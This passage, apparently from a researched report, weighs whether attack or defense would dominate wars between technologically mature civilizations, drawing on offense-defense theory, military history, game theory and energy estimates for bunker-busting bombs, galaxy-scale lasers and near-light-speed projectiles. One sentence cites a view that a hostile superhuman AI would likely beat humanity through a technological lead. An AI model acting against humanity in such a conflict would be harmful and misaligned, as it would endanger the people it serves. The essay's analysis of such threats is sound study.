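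A serious objection from the same discussion is that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they cannot change course fast enough. Defense would then require a large sacrifice even if the weapons themselves took few resources to build, since safety would mean giving up those structures. Millidge says that a prepared defender could survive by diverting a relatively small fraction of its resources, but that fraction does not include the lasting loss of efficiency from dispersal.

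Dispersal could waste a lot of output. Suppose it wastes 1 percent of a galaxy's output for a billion years before anyone attacks. The defender has then lost 10 million years' worth of output. An attacker who spends half its own output on bombardment for a million years uses only 500,000 years' worth, or a twentieth as much. These figures are invented, and they leave out two points in the defender's favor. Dispersal protects against every possible attacker at once, and this attacker would also have to disperse if it wanted to survive retaliation. If both sides lose the same amount to dispersal, those losses cancel out, leaving only the resources used in the fighting, which Millidge compares.

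He also assumes that the two galaxies are about equally rich. The unsigned critique says this makes his result circular, but that is too strong, because a war between equals could have favored the attacker. Equal rivals may be rare, though. If civilizations own whatever they settle, one that started a billion years earlier could hold hundreds of galaxies, and might overwhelm a single galaxy by sending more projectiles than its lasers could engage. Millidge does not estimate the size of the defender's advantage. A rival ten times as rich as the defender would usually win if an attack required three times the defender's resources, but would fail if it required a thousand times as much.

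The list of weapons may also be incomplete. Millidge accepts that new kinds of warfare will be invented, and he leaves out vacuum decay. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay, gives about a 25 percent chance that vacuum decay can be triggered deliberately. Greenblatt treats it as a separate problem because it wins nobody any resources, so his 80 percent estimate covers rivals who want to take what the defender has, but not those who would be satisfied with destroying it.

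## The view that the balance depends on the domain and on how much is spent

Millidge argues that the defender has a large advantage in wars between distant galaxies but only a small one in wars between neighboring stars, although the weapons are the same. The balance may also change when both sides buy more of the weapons they already have. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in at least two kinds of conflict, more spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

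Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is worth much more than twice as much. France did not extend the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in its successful invasion in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

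To describe such cases, they use a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any combination of spending by the two sides. A fixed ratio leaves out this information. It implies that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, it needs $6 million to beat $2 million, which may not be true. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids this problem because it makes the balance depend on what the defender has spent, though they did not emphasize this.

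### Invasions and software flaws

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly along a front. The attacker masses at a few points, but only a limited number of troops can fight effectively in one place. Suppose the front has ten points, the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through at any of them, and at most one unit can fight effectively at each point.

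If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through, and with four, only 0.8. With five, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can fit at most one unit at any point, all of which it would lose. Even a much richer attacker would fail, since its extra troops would have nowhere to fight.

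The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate how the balance can depend on the size of both forces. The Allies used deception to make the German army guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated on five beaches, one of which became congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that much larger forces on both sides would have let Germany defend every plausible site, while much smaller ones might have left the Allies too weak to achieve anything after landing. Nobody can test these alternatives, but a 1991 model of ground combat with several dozen parameters also shows that growth in both forces helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

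Their other model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one, an attacker who spends A units against a defender who spends D can expect to find A × (N − D)/N zero days, as long as neither spends more than N. The table applies this formula to a system with ten flaws.

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort for one expected zero day | Attacker's effort divided by defender's |
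|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 10 | No amount is enough | None |

The technology is the same in every row, but the defense has a slight advantage in the first, the offense has a large one in the middle, and the defense wins outright in the last.

The formula assumes that the two sides search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero day. Parity should make this overlap more common. The online essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* suggests that attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws. It also observes that attackers deliberately look where automated testing has not, so equal tools would not make the two searches identical.

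### When the pattern should appear

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize from these models to any conflict in which an attacker can choose among many points of entry. Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern, though it could also arise without them:

- **Local defense superiority:** An attack on a fully covered point achieves almost nothing.
- **Defensive saturation:** With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
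- **Gap exploitation:** At some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where it has much better coverage than the defender.
- **Aggregative success:** Success at one point is enough for the attack as a whole to achieve something, and failure at every point means that it fails.

They doubt that missile defense meets the condition of saturation. In their example, a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of 100 and ten get through in an attack of 1,000, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors in the larger attack. To saturate the defense, the ship would have to surround itself with a virtual wall of interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way or destroy each other.

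Drones might do better because a defensive swarm could hover around the target, coordinate closely and attack several enemy drones one after another. The swarm might therefore be able to fill the surrounding air, an outcome Garfinkel and Dafoe call "plausible but far from certain". They compare numbers of weapons, so their comparison doesn't depend on what missiles or drones cost.

The result for missiles depends on counting hits against a single ship. The share of missiles that get through stays at 1 percent, so if targets and missiles both grow tenfold in number, ten hits destroy the same share of targets as one did before. More missiles on both sides are therefore worse for a civilization on one planet, but could make little difference to one that adds habitats as fast as its rival adds weapons. Defensive lasers would also avoid the problem of colliding interceptors, although lasers have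 limited capacity too.

### An illustration with numbers

An invented example shows how much the level of spending can matter. Suppose each side spends s units. The defender covers a fraction 0.2s of the entry points, and the attacker tries s of them, choosing each independently at random. An attempt fails only at a covered point, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (0.2s)^s. The last column shows the case with twice as many entry points, where each unit of defensive spending covers only a tenth of them.

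| Spending by each side | Chance of a breach | Chance with twice as many entry points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.97 |

With five units, the defender is either perfectly safe or almost certain to suffer a breach, depending only on the number of entry points. With twice as many entry points, it would need ten units to be safe.

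The example assumes that one breach is enough. Lohn lists the need for only one success as an advantage for the attacker in cyber conflict, but he also lists the attacker's need to penetrate all the defenses as an advantage for the defender. Which advantage matters more depends on how the defender arranges its defenses. If an attacker had to breach two independent layers, with four units on each side at each layer, its chance of success would fall from 0.59 to about 0.35.

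Garfinkel and Dafoe identify three ways technology can shift the balance between offense and defense: it can create a new form of conflict, change how well a given force performs in an existing one, or change how much force the two sides bring. The first two end at technological maturity, but a mature civilization can still decide to build twice as many lasers. Physics alone therefore does not decide the balance at maturity, which also depends on the level of spending and the number of entry points.

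Someone who thinks physics decides the balance could reply that physics also determines how much is spent. A galaxy contains a certain amount of energy, and rivals who choose their best strategies will spend a predictable share of it. The reply is reasonable if both sides will spend whatever survival requires. It is weaker if they also value other things, because the share they spend on war then depends on what they want, which physics doesn't determine.

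### Six domains, judged separately

Differences between domains are also a reason to doubt that there is a single balance. T.X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues that technology is making the defense dominant again in battles between major powers, but he reaches this conclusion by assessing each domain separately. The table summarizes his judgments in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021).

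| Domain | Which side has the advantage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Increasingly the defense | Defenders can watch from hidden positions, while attackers have to move and so reveal themselves |
| Sea | Defense near coasts and straits, offense in the deep ocean | Missiles on land are easier to hide and supply than ships, but their reach is limited |
| Air | Increasingly the defense, if laser and microwave weapons work | Defenders can use the power grid, while attackers must carry their power supply |
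| Space | Probably the defense | Large numbers of small satellites are hard to destroy and quick to replace |
| Cyber | Disputed | Espionage works well, but attempts to disrupt or destroy have had limited success |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Defense on land, if it has prepared | Defenders can use fiber-optic cables, powerful jammers and hardened electronics |

Several of these reasons could also apply between stars, where a defender could draw on a nearby star's power and an attacker would have to travel. Others might not, such as the defender's ability to hide. Hammes's defenders hide among buildings, hills and ordinary equipment, but the space around a habitat has much less clutter.

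Hammes mentions one exception on land, Azerbaijan's successful attack on Armenian forces that relied on twentieth-century weapons and ideas. Parity would rule out such a mismatch in weapons, though a mature civilization could still use its weapons badly.

His judgments are qualitative, and he does not calculate what either side would have to spend. Other specialists disagree with some of them. On cyber conflict, he cites the Stuxnet attack, which reportedly damaged about a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges while Iranian production increased. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, holds that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades. The two are partly measuring different things, since an attacker can steal a lot of information without doing lasting physical damage.

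Success in one domain can make attack easier in another, so six separate judgments do not give an overall one. For instance, an attacker who jams an enemy's radar can then bomb from the air with much less risk. Hammes expects attacks across several domains to become more powerful, but also far harder to coordinate than a defense. If an attacker could achieve its whole aim in one domain, the overall balance would depend mostly on the domain where the defender was weakest.

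### Whether a mature civilization would reach saturation

A civilization with the resources of a galaxy might not always be able to cover every point of entry, because a larger civilization also has more to cover. If its habitats multiply as fast as its defenses, the covered fraction stays the same while a rival that has grown equally large makes more attempts. If it covers 90 percent of the entry points, five random attempts have a 41 percent chance of finding a gap, and 50 attempts have a 99.5 percent chance.

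Projectiles can approach a planet from any direction, so the defender also has to guard a sphere around it. If each installation can guard a fixed area, intercepting projectiles twice as far away takes four times as many installations. A defender who wants more time to respond therefore has to spend more to reach saturation.

Saturation also helps only where local defense is superior. Interceptors would not save a planet from a galaxy's lasers, however many surrounded it.

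Millidge's scattered defender could survive without ever reaching saturation, because a single local success would no longer gain the attacker anything significant. The defender would need near-perfect coverage only for things it could not do without.

The models in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper have only one round, in which both sides use everything they have. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that further rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they have not explored this in depth. In a war that lasts millions of years, the outcome could depend a lot on whether the defender repairs its coverage faster than the attacker wears it down.

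A defender also has to pay for coverage before the attack. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many companies never do, partly because they don't expect to be attacked. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A civilization that had seen no enemy for a billion years might also choose not to pay for coverage.

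### When new gaps keep appearing

In the model of software flaws, no new flaws appear while the two sides search. Suppose instead that 100 new flaws appear every year and the defender fixes half of all open flaws each year. The number still open at the end of the year settles at 100. If the defender fixes 90 percent each year, it settles at about 11. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how fixing a larger share of flaws can reduce the number left open without ever producing the complete safety of the original model.

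The web browser Firefox offers a small real test of whether defenders can find all of a program's flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for 271 flaws that an Anthropic AI model had found. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, argued that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all. But in November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a later model had found 81 more. Unless all 81 came from code written after the first search, that search missed some flaws. The number alone doesn't show how many came from newer code.

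*AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Firefox's developers now spend 27 percent of their engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Mozilla warns that if AI tools write code too complex for people to understand, new flaws could appear as fast as anyone can find them.

Technological maturity could make this easier. A civilization with nothing left to invent could keep the same designs for millions of years, so their flaws would be finite and a long enough search might find nearly all of them. The civilization would still have to distribute the repairs. The security specialist Schneier (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026) agrees that the new tools favor defenders, but only if defenders can get fixes to users quickly. In a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, a fix could take up to 100,000 years to arrive, and a nearby attacker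 who had found the same flaw could exploit it before then.

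## The view that intelligence and organization still decide

A civilization that can send repairs to all its habitats quickly has an organizational advantage over one that can't, even if both have the same technology and know about the same flaws. The argument from physics excludes such advantages by assuming that rivals are equal in technology, resources and skill. People who think intelligence and organization still decide the balance reject at least one of these assumptions.

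### A rival that matures first

Civilizations start at different times, so one will probably reach technological maturity before the other. If it attacks while its rival is still developing, it may win with better weapons, even if physics would favor the defender between equals. The online explainer *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* similarly considers the offense-defense balance less relevant to a conflict between humanity and a hostile superhuman AI, because the AI would probably have a large technological lead.

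The lead a civilization needs depends on how far away its rival is. A civilization that matures 1,000 years early and immediately launches weapons at half the speed of light can hit a rival before it matures only if that rival is within 500 light-years. An attack from the Milky Way on Andromeda at the same speed would require a lead of 5 million years.

A head start can also leave a lasting advantage in resources. Suppose two civilizations 1,000 light-years apart both spread outward at half the speed of light, and one starts 1,000 years before the other. When they meet, the older one has spread 750 light-years and the younger one 250, so the older one holds about 27 times as much space. The younger one may soon match the older one's technology, but the older one will already have settled most of the territory.

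Parity may therefore be rare. That doesn't show that intelligence decides, because the older civilization may simply have evolved on an older planet.

### How armies use what they have

Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, argued that the balance depends mainly on the strategies and tactics each side chooses, which he calls force employment. Most theorists had assumed that it depends on technology. Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's later book *Military Power*, describes the methods armies have used since 1918 to survive modern firepower. Small units move independently, stay under cover and combine different kinds of weapons, while commanders arrange their defenses in depth and keep troops in reserve. Biddle calls these methods the modern system and holds that they protect an army from much of the effect of enemy weapons.

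Biddle tested the theory on three battles that seemed to favor explanations based on numbers or technology: the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British Operation Goodwood in Normandy in 1944, and the Gulf War of 1991. He also used statistics and computer simulations. Owens reports that the theory outperformed its rivals in every case. In an earlier essay on the Gulf War, Biddle had argued that the coalition's advanced weapons mainly made Iraqi mistakes more damaging, which increased the effect of the difference in skill.

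Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, found a similar pattern in the first nine months of Russia's full-scale invasion. In September 2022 Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometers around Kharkiv in less than two weeks, while its offensive at Kherson made only limited progress for over a month. Both the breakthroughs and the stalemates involved tanks and modern precision weapons. The results differed mainly because Russia had placed its better units in deep, prepared positions at Kherson and left Kharkiv thinly defended.

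Owens's main objection is that the German army fought more skillfully than its opponents in both world wars and still lost both. He attributes this to the Allies' greater resources and to bad German strategy, although bad strategy is also a failure of skill. Another scholar's review, *Military Power* (2005), describes Biddle's claim more modestly, as saying that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology. Biddle has called the record of predictions based on force employment "poor," according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018). The article also reports his view that nobody has found empirical support for the rule that attackers need three times the defender's forces.

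Biddle's evidence may even support the argument from physics. He writes that when both sides are skilled at modern warfare, the result has often been slow attrition with heavy losses, and that deep, prepared defenses have prevented quick breakthroughs for more than a century. Differences in skill explain why outcomes vary, but equally skilled armies tend to get much the same result even as weapons change. Equally skilled civilizations might also get a consistent result, though land battles are poor evidence of whether it would favor attack or defense in space.

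But mature civilizations might not be equally skilled. Owens notes that an autocratic government may refuse to give junior officers the freedom that the modern system requires. Such a government can know the best method and still reject it to protect its control. A mature civilization could face the same choice. Scattered habitats would often have to fight without waiting for orders, so a ruler who feared their independence might keep them close together, where they would be easier to hit.

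### Whether technology ever set the balance

Keir Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined four developments since 1850: railroads, better artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Many theorists expected greater mobility to help attackers and greater firepower to help defenders. But according to Damon Coletta's review of Lieber's book *War and the Engineers*, Lieber found that railroads and tanks could also serve defensive goals, and that attackers could overcome firepower by taking cover or, in the nuclear era, through brinkmanship.

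Lieber accepts that technology "can occasionally favor offense or defense." He concludes more firmly that beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. This conclusion concerns why wars start, and it could be true even if physics made attack much easier than defense.

Coletta criticizes Lieber for separating equipment from the methods armies use with it. Lieber defends this partly by arguing that powerful armies quickly learn to make the best use of new technology, but Coletta points to research on Germany's long reorganization and experimentation between the world wars. Lieber's assumption also conflicts with Biddle's evidence that armies differ widely in skill. If Lieber is right about how quickly armies learn, it is reasonable to assume that technologically mature rivals are equally skilled, which supports the argument that physical law sets the balance.

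In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), Sean Lynn-Jones, then editor of *International Security*, proposes isolating the effect of technology with an imagined yearly military exercise. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any existing conventional weapons, and the attacking commander gets larger and larger sums until the attack reliably succeeds. The amount the attacker needs measures the balance between offense and defense. The argument from physics amounts to a similar exercise in which the commanders can choose any weapon that could ever exist. Lynn-Jones adds that in practice factors other than technology also change, and that political and military skill may determine how states use new weapons.

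Maxwell Tabarrok goes further and argues that the balance has rarely changed despite huge technical progress. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* cites his examples from computing and biology. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but no major country has gained a decisive advantage in cyber conflict. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable increase in biological attacks. He also points out that the share of people killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes.

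His tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own systems, so a technology that makes attack easier helps and harms the same state. Defenders also adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would have reason to buy almost any effective protection that cost less than the ship.

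Critics reply that cannons and machine guns did shift the balance. They consider deaths a poor measure of the balance because the death rate depends on how often states fight as well as how easily one can defeat another. Technology could also leave the balance between states unchanged while making a lone attacker far more dangerous.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that the balance has been stable. Even if it had been stable, a constant physical or geographical cause could explain that as well as human adaptation could. Adaptation also requires a countermeasure that is physically possible and affordable.

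### Games of hiding and bluffing

Many contests depend on guessing what the other side will do. A defender may move its weapons in secret, and an attacker may feint, if they can fool the other side's sensors. Suppose a defender has a large site worth 3 units, a small one worth 1, and a single shield that fully protects the site it covers. The attacker can strike only one site and can't see the shield. The table shows the attacker's gain, which equals the defender's loss.

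| | Shield on the large site | Shield on the small site |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the large site | 0 | 3 |
| Strike the small site | 1 | 0 |

If the defender always shields the large site, an attacker who expects this will strike the small one and gain 1. The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set odds. If it shields the large site with probability p, a strike there gains 3(1 − p) on average, and a strike on the small site gains p. When p is 3/4, the attacker gains 0.75 on average whichever site it strikes. The attacker can guarantee the same average by striking the large site at random a quarter of the time.

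Intelligence helps if one side can predict the other's choices. Against this mixed strategy, an attacker who always knew where the shield was would gain 1 in three-quarters of cases and 3 in the rest, an average of 1.5, which is twice the average without that knowledge.

But a mature defender could base its choices on radioactive decay, which is unpredictable as far as physicists know. If it also kept those choices secret, even a far more intelligent attacker could not average more than 0.75. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player game with a finite number of options, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has a value that each side can guarantee on average. This value depends only on the payoffs, which in war depend on resources and on what weapons can physically do. For example, if the shield stopped only half of all strikes, the attacker could average at least 1.5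 by always striking the large site, however the defender randomized.

Bluffing therefore does not by itself make the result independent of physics when the players are equally able. Chance, rather than skill, would still decide any single strike.

This reply works less well when one side's gain is not the other's loss, as in most wars, where both lose whatever the fighting destroys. Suppose two civilizations want the same empty star system, which is worth 2 units, and each would lose 10 units in a war over it. If one is sure to take the system, the other does best to stay away, whichever one that is. Physics and resources are the same in both outcomes, so they can't determine which one occurs. Reputation, timing or a credible threat could, and brinkmanship is a contest over which side stays away.

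### Limits on thought

Von Neumann's result also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the best strategy. In chess, perfect play by both sides would always produce the same outcome, but nobody knows which one, and strong players beat weak ones with identical pieces. A war between mature civilizations would have far more possibilities. There are about 4 trillion ways to divide 100 identical lasers among ten sites, and about 10^600 ways to divide 1,000 among 1,000 sites.

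Physics limits how many of these plans a civilization could examine. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, that is about 3 × 10^−23 joules. A civilization that used all the Milky Way's starlight, about 10^37 watts, for ten billion years could erase about 10^77 bits. Computers that avoid erasing information could do more with the same energy, but no known method comes close to letting them examine every plan. For some problems, shortcuts make that unnecessary, though probably not for every problem a war would raise.

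Limits on computing make both sides imperfect, but they don't necessarily make one side better. Two copies of the same chess program on identical computers both make mistakes, yet they are equally good players. At maturity both rivals would have the best planning programs as well as the best weapons, so with equal computing power they might be equally fallible.

Technologically mature civilizations could still differ in skill if they organized their thinking differently. A signal can cross the Earth and return in less than a tenth of a second, but it needs 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way and return. An Earth-sized mind could therefore complete about 70 trillion of these round trips in the time a galaxy-sized mind took to complete one. A galaxy-wide civilization that made every decision centrally would respond to most attacks far too late. If it let each region decide for itself, it would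 respond sooner, but the regions might duplicate each other's work or turn on each other. Physical law sets these delays but doesn't determine how much independence a civilization gives its regions.

How much such a difference matters depends on how large an advantage one side would have if both were equally skilled. Suppose poor organization wastes half of a defender's forces, so that an attacker needs a force only half as large to defeat it. That could easily decide a war between neighboring stars, where Millidge thinks the defender has only a small advantage. But if a defender in a distant galaxy started with a thousandfold advantage, it would still have a five-hundredfold one.

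## How the energy needed to destroy compares with the energy needed to protect

Differences in skill matter less if physics gives one side a large energy advantage. People who think physics favors the attacker often cite the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of matter look the same from outside, so a heap of parts has more of it than a working machine. The law implies that machines wear out without upkeep and that wreckage doesn't reassemble itself.

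The law also sets a minimum energy for restoring order, but it is tiny. In the earlier example, a device had 10^100 possible arrangements and worked in only one. By Landauer's principle, restoring that arrangement must release at least kT ln(10^100) of heat. At room temperature this is about 10^−18 joules, the energy of two or three photons of visible light. Moving the parts takes far more energy, depending on how heavy they are and what holds them in place.

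The second law of thermodynamics does not determine how hard something is to break. Graphite is a more stable form of carbon than diamond at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last for billions of years because rearranging their atoms into graphite would take a lot of energy. Breaking walls or rock also requires overcoming an energy barrier.

The argument from probability can even favor the defender. A projectile fired at a distant habitat has to follow one of the few paths that reach it, so the defender can succeed by deflecting it onto almost any other path. No general law determines which side needs more energy, because that depends on the target and the weapon.

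### A city and one warhead

A city is an easy target because its buildings aren't hardened and its own fuel can supply part of the energy that destroys it. Suppose a 15-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, ignites 10 square kilometers containing 10 kilograms of wood per square meter. The fire releases about 1.6 × 10^15 joules, or 25 times the energy of the bomb. The amount of wood is an assumption, and a concrete city would burn less.

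Stronger buildings help only a little. The National Research Council, in *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), considered sites 100 meters in radius that could withstand a blast pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, about 20 times the pressure that collapses an ordinary house. A nuclear weapon of less than 10 kilotons could destroy such a site with a probability of at least 95 percent.

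Intercepting a nuclear warhead takes far less energy than withstanding its explosion. A 300-kilogram warhead falling at 7 kilometers per second has the kinetic energy of less than 2 tons of TNT, and an interceptor that hits it head-on can use that energy to destroy it. A 300-kiloton explosion would release about 170,000 times as much energy. The defender therefore has the energy advantage until the warhead arrives, when it passes to the attacker. Hitting such a small, fast object requires precision, which makes interceptors much more expensive than one would expect from the energy they need.

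### A bunker under rock

Rock protects a bunker because a shock weakens as it spreads through a volume that grows with the cube of the distance from the explosion. If a tunnel collapses at a certain level of stress, an explosion can collapse it down to a depth of roughly R = cW^(1/3), where W is the explosive yield and c depends on the rock and the tunnel. Under this cube-root scaling, a bunker twice as deep takes about eight times the yield to destroy, and one ten times as deep takes about 1,000 times the yield.

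An attacker can offset some of this by exploding the bomb underground, because a bomb on the surface loses most of its energy to the air. The National Research Council estimated that 300 kilotons only 3 meters down would shake the ground about as much as 6 megatons on the surface. In *Bunker Busters*, a report for the US Congress, Medalia (2005) put the gain at 20 to 50 times for a bomb that burrows perhaps 10 meters. The table uses the Council's figures for a tunnel in granite that suffers severe damage at a stress of 1 kilobar, or about 1,000 times atmospheric pressure.

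| Weapon | Greatest depth of severe damage |
|---|---|
| 300 kilotons on the surface | 125 m |
| 1 megaton on the surface | 186 m |
| 5.6 megatons on the surface | 363 m |
| 300 kilotons, 3 meters underground | 389 m |

Between the first two rows the depth grows by a factor of 1.49, as cube-root scaling predicts. Between the second and third it grows by a factor of 1.95 instead of the predicted 1.78. This gap is within the uncertainty in estimates of shock at depth, which the Council expected to be at least a factor of two.

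These depths are also optimistic for the attacker. At around 350 to 400 meters, the burrowing weapon has only about an even chance of success, even if half of all such weapons land within 10 meters of the aim point. For a 95 percent chance, the bunker can be no deeper than about 250 meters. The calculations also assume that the attacker knows the bunker's exact location and layout, which the Council considered unlikely for most real targets.

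A bomb that burrows to a modest depth already puts nearly all its energy into the ground, so burrowing further gains the attacker little. To reach deeper bunkers, the attacker then has to increase the yield with the cube of the bunker's depth. The energy the defender needs for digging rises much more slowly. Lifting the rock from a 10,000-cubic-meter chamber 250 meters down takes at least 6.6 × 10^10 joules, the energy of about 16 tons of TNT. At 500 meters, lifting it takes twice as much energy, while the burrowing bomb needs a yield of about 2.4 megatons instead of 300 kilotons for the same chance of success.

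Digging takes many times the minimum energy, since workers must also break the rock, support the walls and bring in air. Still, the deepest mines reach nearly 4 kilometers. Collapsing a bunker at that depth would take roughly 300 megatons even with a bomb that burrows, about six times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Below that depth, heat from the Earth's interior makes each further kilometer harder to live in.

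A deep bunker does not protect the people above it. According to *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005), an earth-penetrating weapon could kill up to a million people or more in a heavily populated area. An explosion barely strong enough to destroy the bunker can therefore be far stronger than needed to destroy the city above it.

The area that a blast destroys on the surface grows with W^(2/3), so eight bombs, each with an eighth of the yield, together destroy about twice the area of one large bomb. Dividing the explosives this way is therefore more efficient against a city, but only the large bomb might reach the bunker.

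### How the attack on Fordow avoided the rock

Cube-root scaling assumes that the shock has to travel through intact rock. In June 2025 the United States attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant about 90 meters underground, with large conventional bombs. According to Good Morning America (2025), 12 bombs fell down two ventilation shafts. PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes* reported that the Iranians had covered the shafts with concrete, but the first bomb removed one slab and four more followed it down the main shaft.

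Cube-root scaling of the Council's figures suggests that a nuclear weapon exploded 3 meters underground would need a yield of about 4 kilotons to collapse a tunnel 90 meters down. The 12 bombs carried about 30 tons of explosive, roughly a hundredth as much. The comparison is rough because Fordow's rock and tunnels differ from those in the calculation and the attackers could succeed without collapsing anything. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, expected "very significant damage" partly because the centrifuges that enrich uranium are extremely sensitive to vibration. Its director, Rafael Grossi, soon said the centrifuges were no longer running, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA chief*.

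It is still uncertain how much the attack achieved. CBS News (2025) reported that a leaked preliminary assessment by US military intelligence found the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. The Pentagon disputed that assessment. A year later, inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). According to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026), Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that he had no evidence of repairs.

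The attackers also used far more energy than the bombs released. Burning about 3 tonnes of jet fuel releases as much energy as all 12 explosive charges, and one B-2 bomber carries about 75 tonnes of fuel. The attackers had prepared for 15 years, and Janes reported that they knew the thickness of each concrete cap. The attack therefore shows that a site's openings limit how well it is protected, and that an attacker with good information needs much less explosive.

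The Council found that information can also replace energy in attacks on surface targets. A 95 percent chance of success against a missile silo that withstands 1,000 pounds per square inch takes about 70 kilotons if half of the weapons land within 100 meters of the target, but less than 1 kiloton if half land within 10 meters.

### A planet in a beam

The energy needed to pull apart all the matter in a uniform sphere against gravity is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the sphere's mass and R is its radius. For the Earth, this binding energy is about 2 × 10^32 joules. The galaxy-wide 10^35-watt laser in Millidge's scenario would deliver that much energy in about 2 milliseconds, rather than the microseconds that he and Wiblin give.

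The Earth would take much longer to break apart than the two milliseconds needed to deliver the energy. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the planet, and debris moving at escape speed would need almost ten minutes to travel one Earth radius. This delay would not help the inhabitants, because boiling away the oceans takes only about 4 × 10^27 joules, which the Sun gives off in about ten seconds. That is some 60,000 times less than the energy needed to blow the planet apart.

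Vaporizing a kilogram of rock takes about 10^7 joules, so the full beam could vaporize 10^28 kilograms of shield each second. At that rate, a shield with the mass of the Sun would last a little over three minutes. The vapor would block some of the light, so the shield might last longer, but the defense would still use up an enormous amount of material.

A planet orbiting its star cannot dodge such a beam. Even if the attacker lost track of the Earth and spread the beam over the whole disk inside the Earth's orbit, the light would still be about a billion times as strong as sunlight. That is enough to boil the oceans in 20 seconds and blow the planet apart in two weeks. The attacker therefore has an overwhelming energy advantage if it can focus a beam this tightly from so far away.

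### A projectile near light speed

A projectile of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ grows without limit as the projectile approaches that speed. At 90 percent of light speed, γ is about 2.3, so each kilogram carries 1.2 × 10^17 joules, which *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), an online essay, equates to 28 megatons of TNT. That is enough energy to vaporize about 12 million tonnes of rock, so armor is a poor defense.

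The defender can push the projectile aside instead. Suppose it weighs 1 kilogram, is one light-day away when the defender's lasers reach it, and has to miss by 1,000 kilometers.

1. At 90 percent of light speed, the projectile will arrive in about 96,000 seconds.
2. To drift 1,000 kilometers in that time, it needs a sideways speed of about 10 meters per second.
3. Its sideways momentum is then γ × 1 kilogram × 10.4 meters per second, or about 24 kilogram-meters per second.
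4. Light carries momentum equal to its energy divided by c, so the projectile has to absorb about 7 × 10^9 joules of light from the side.

This is about one 16-millionth of the projectile's energy. The advantage shrinks as the projectile gets closer, because a push has less time to take effect.

| Distance when the push begins | Sideways speed needed | Absorbed light needed | Projectile's energy divided by absorbed light |
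|---|---|---|---|
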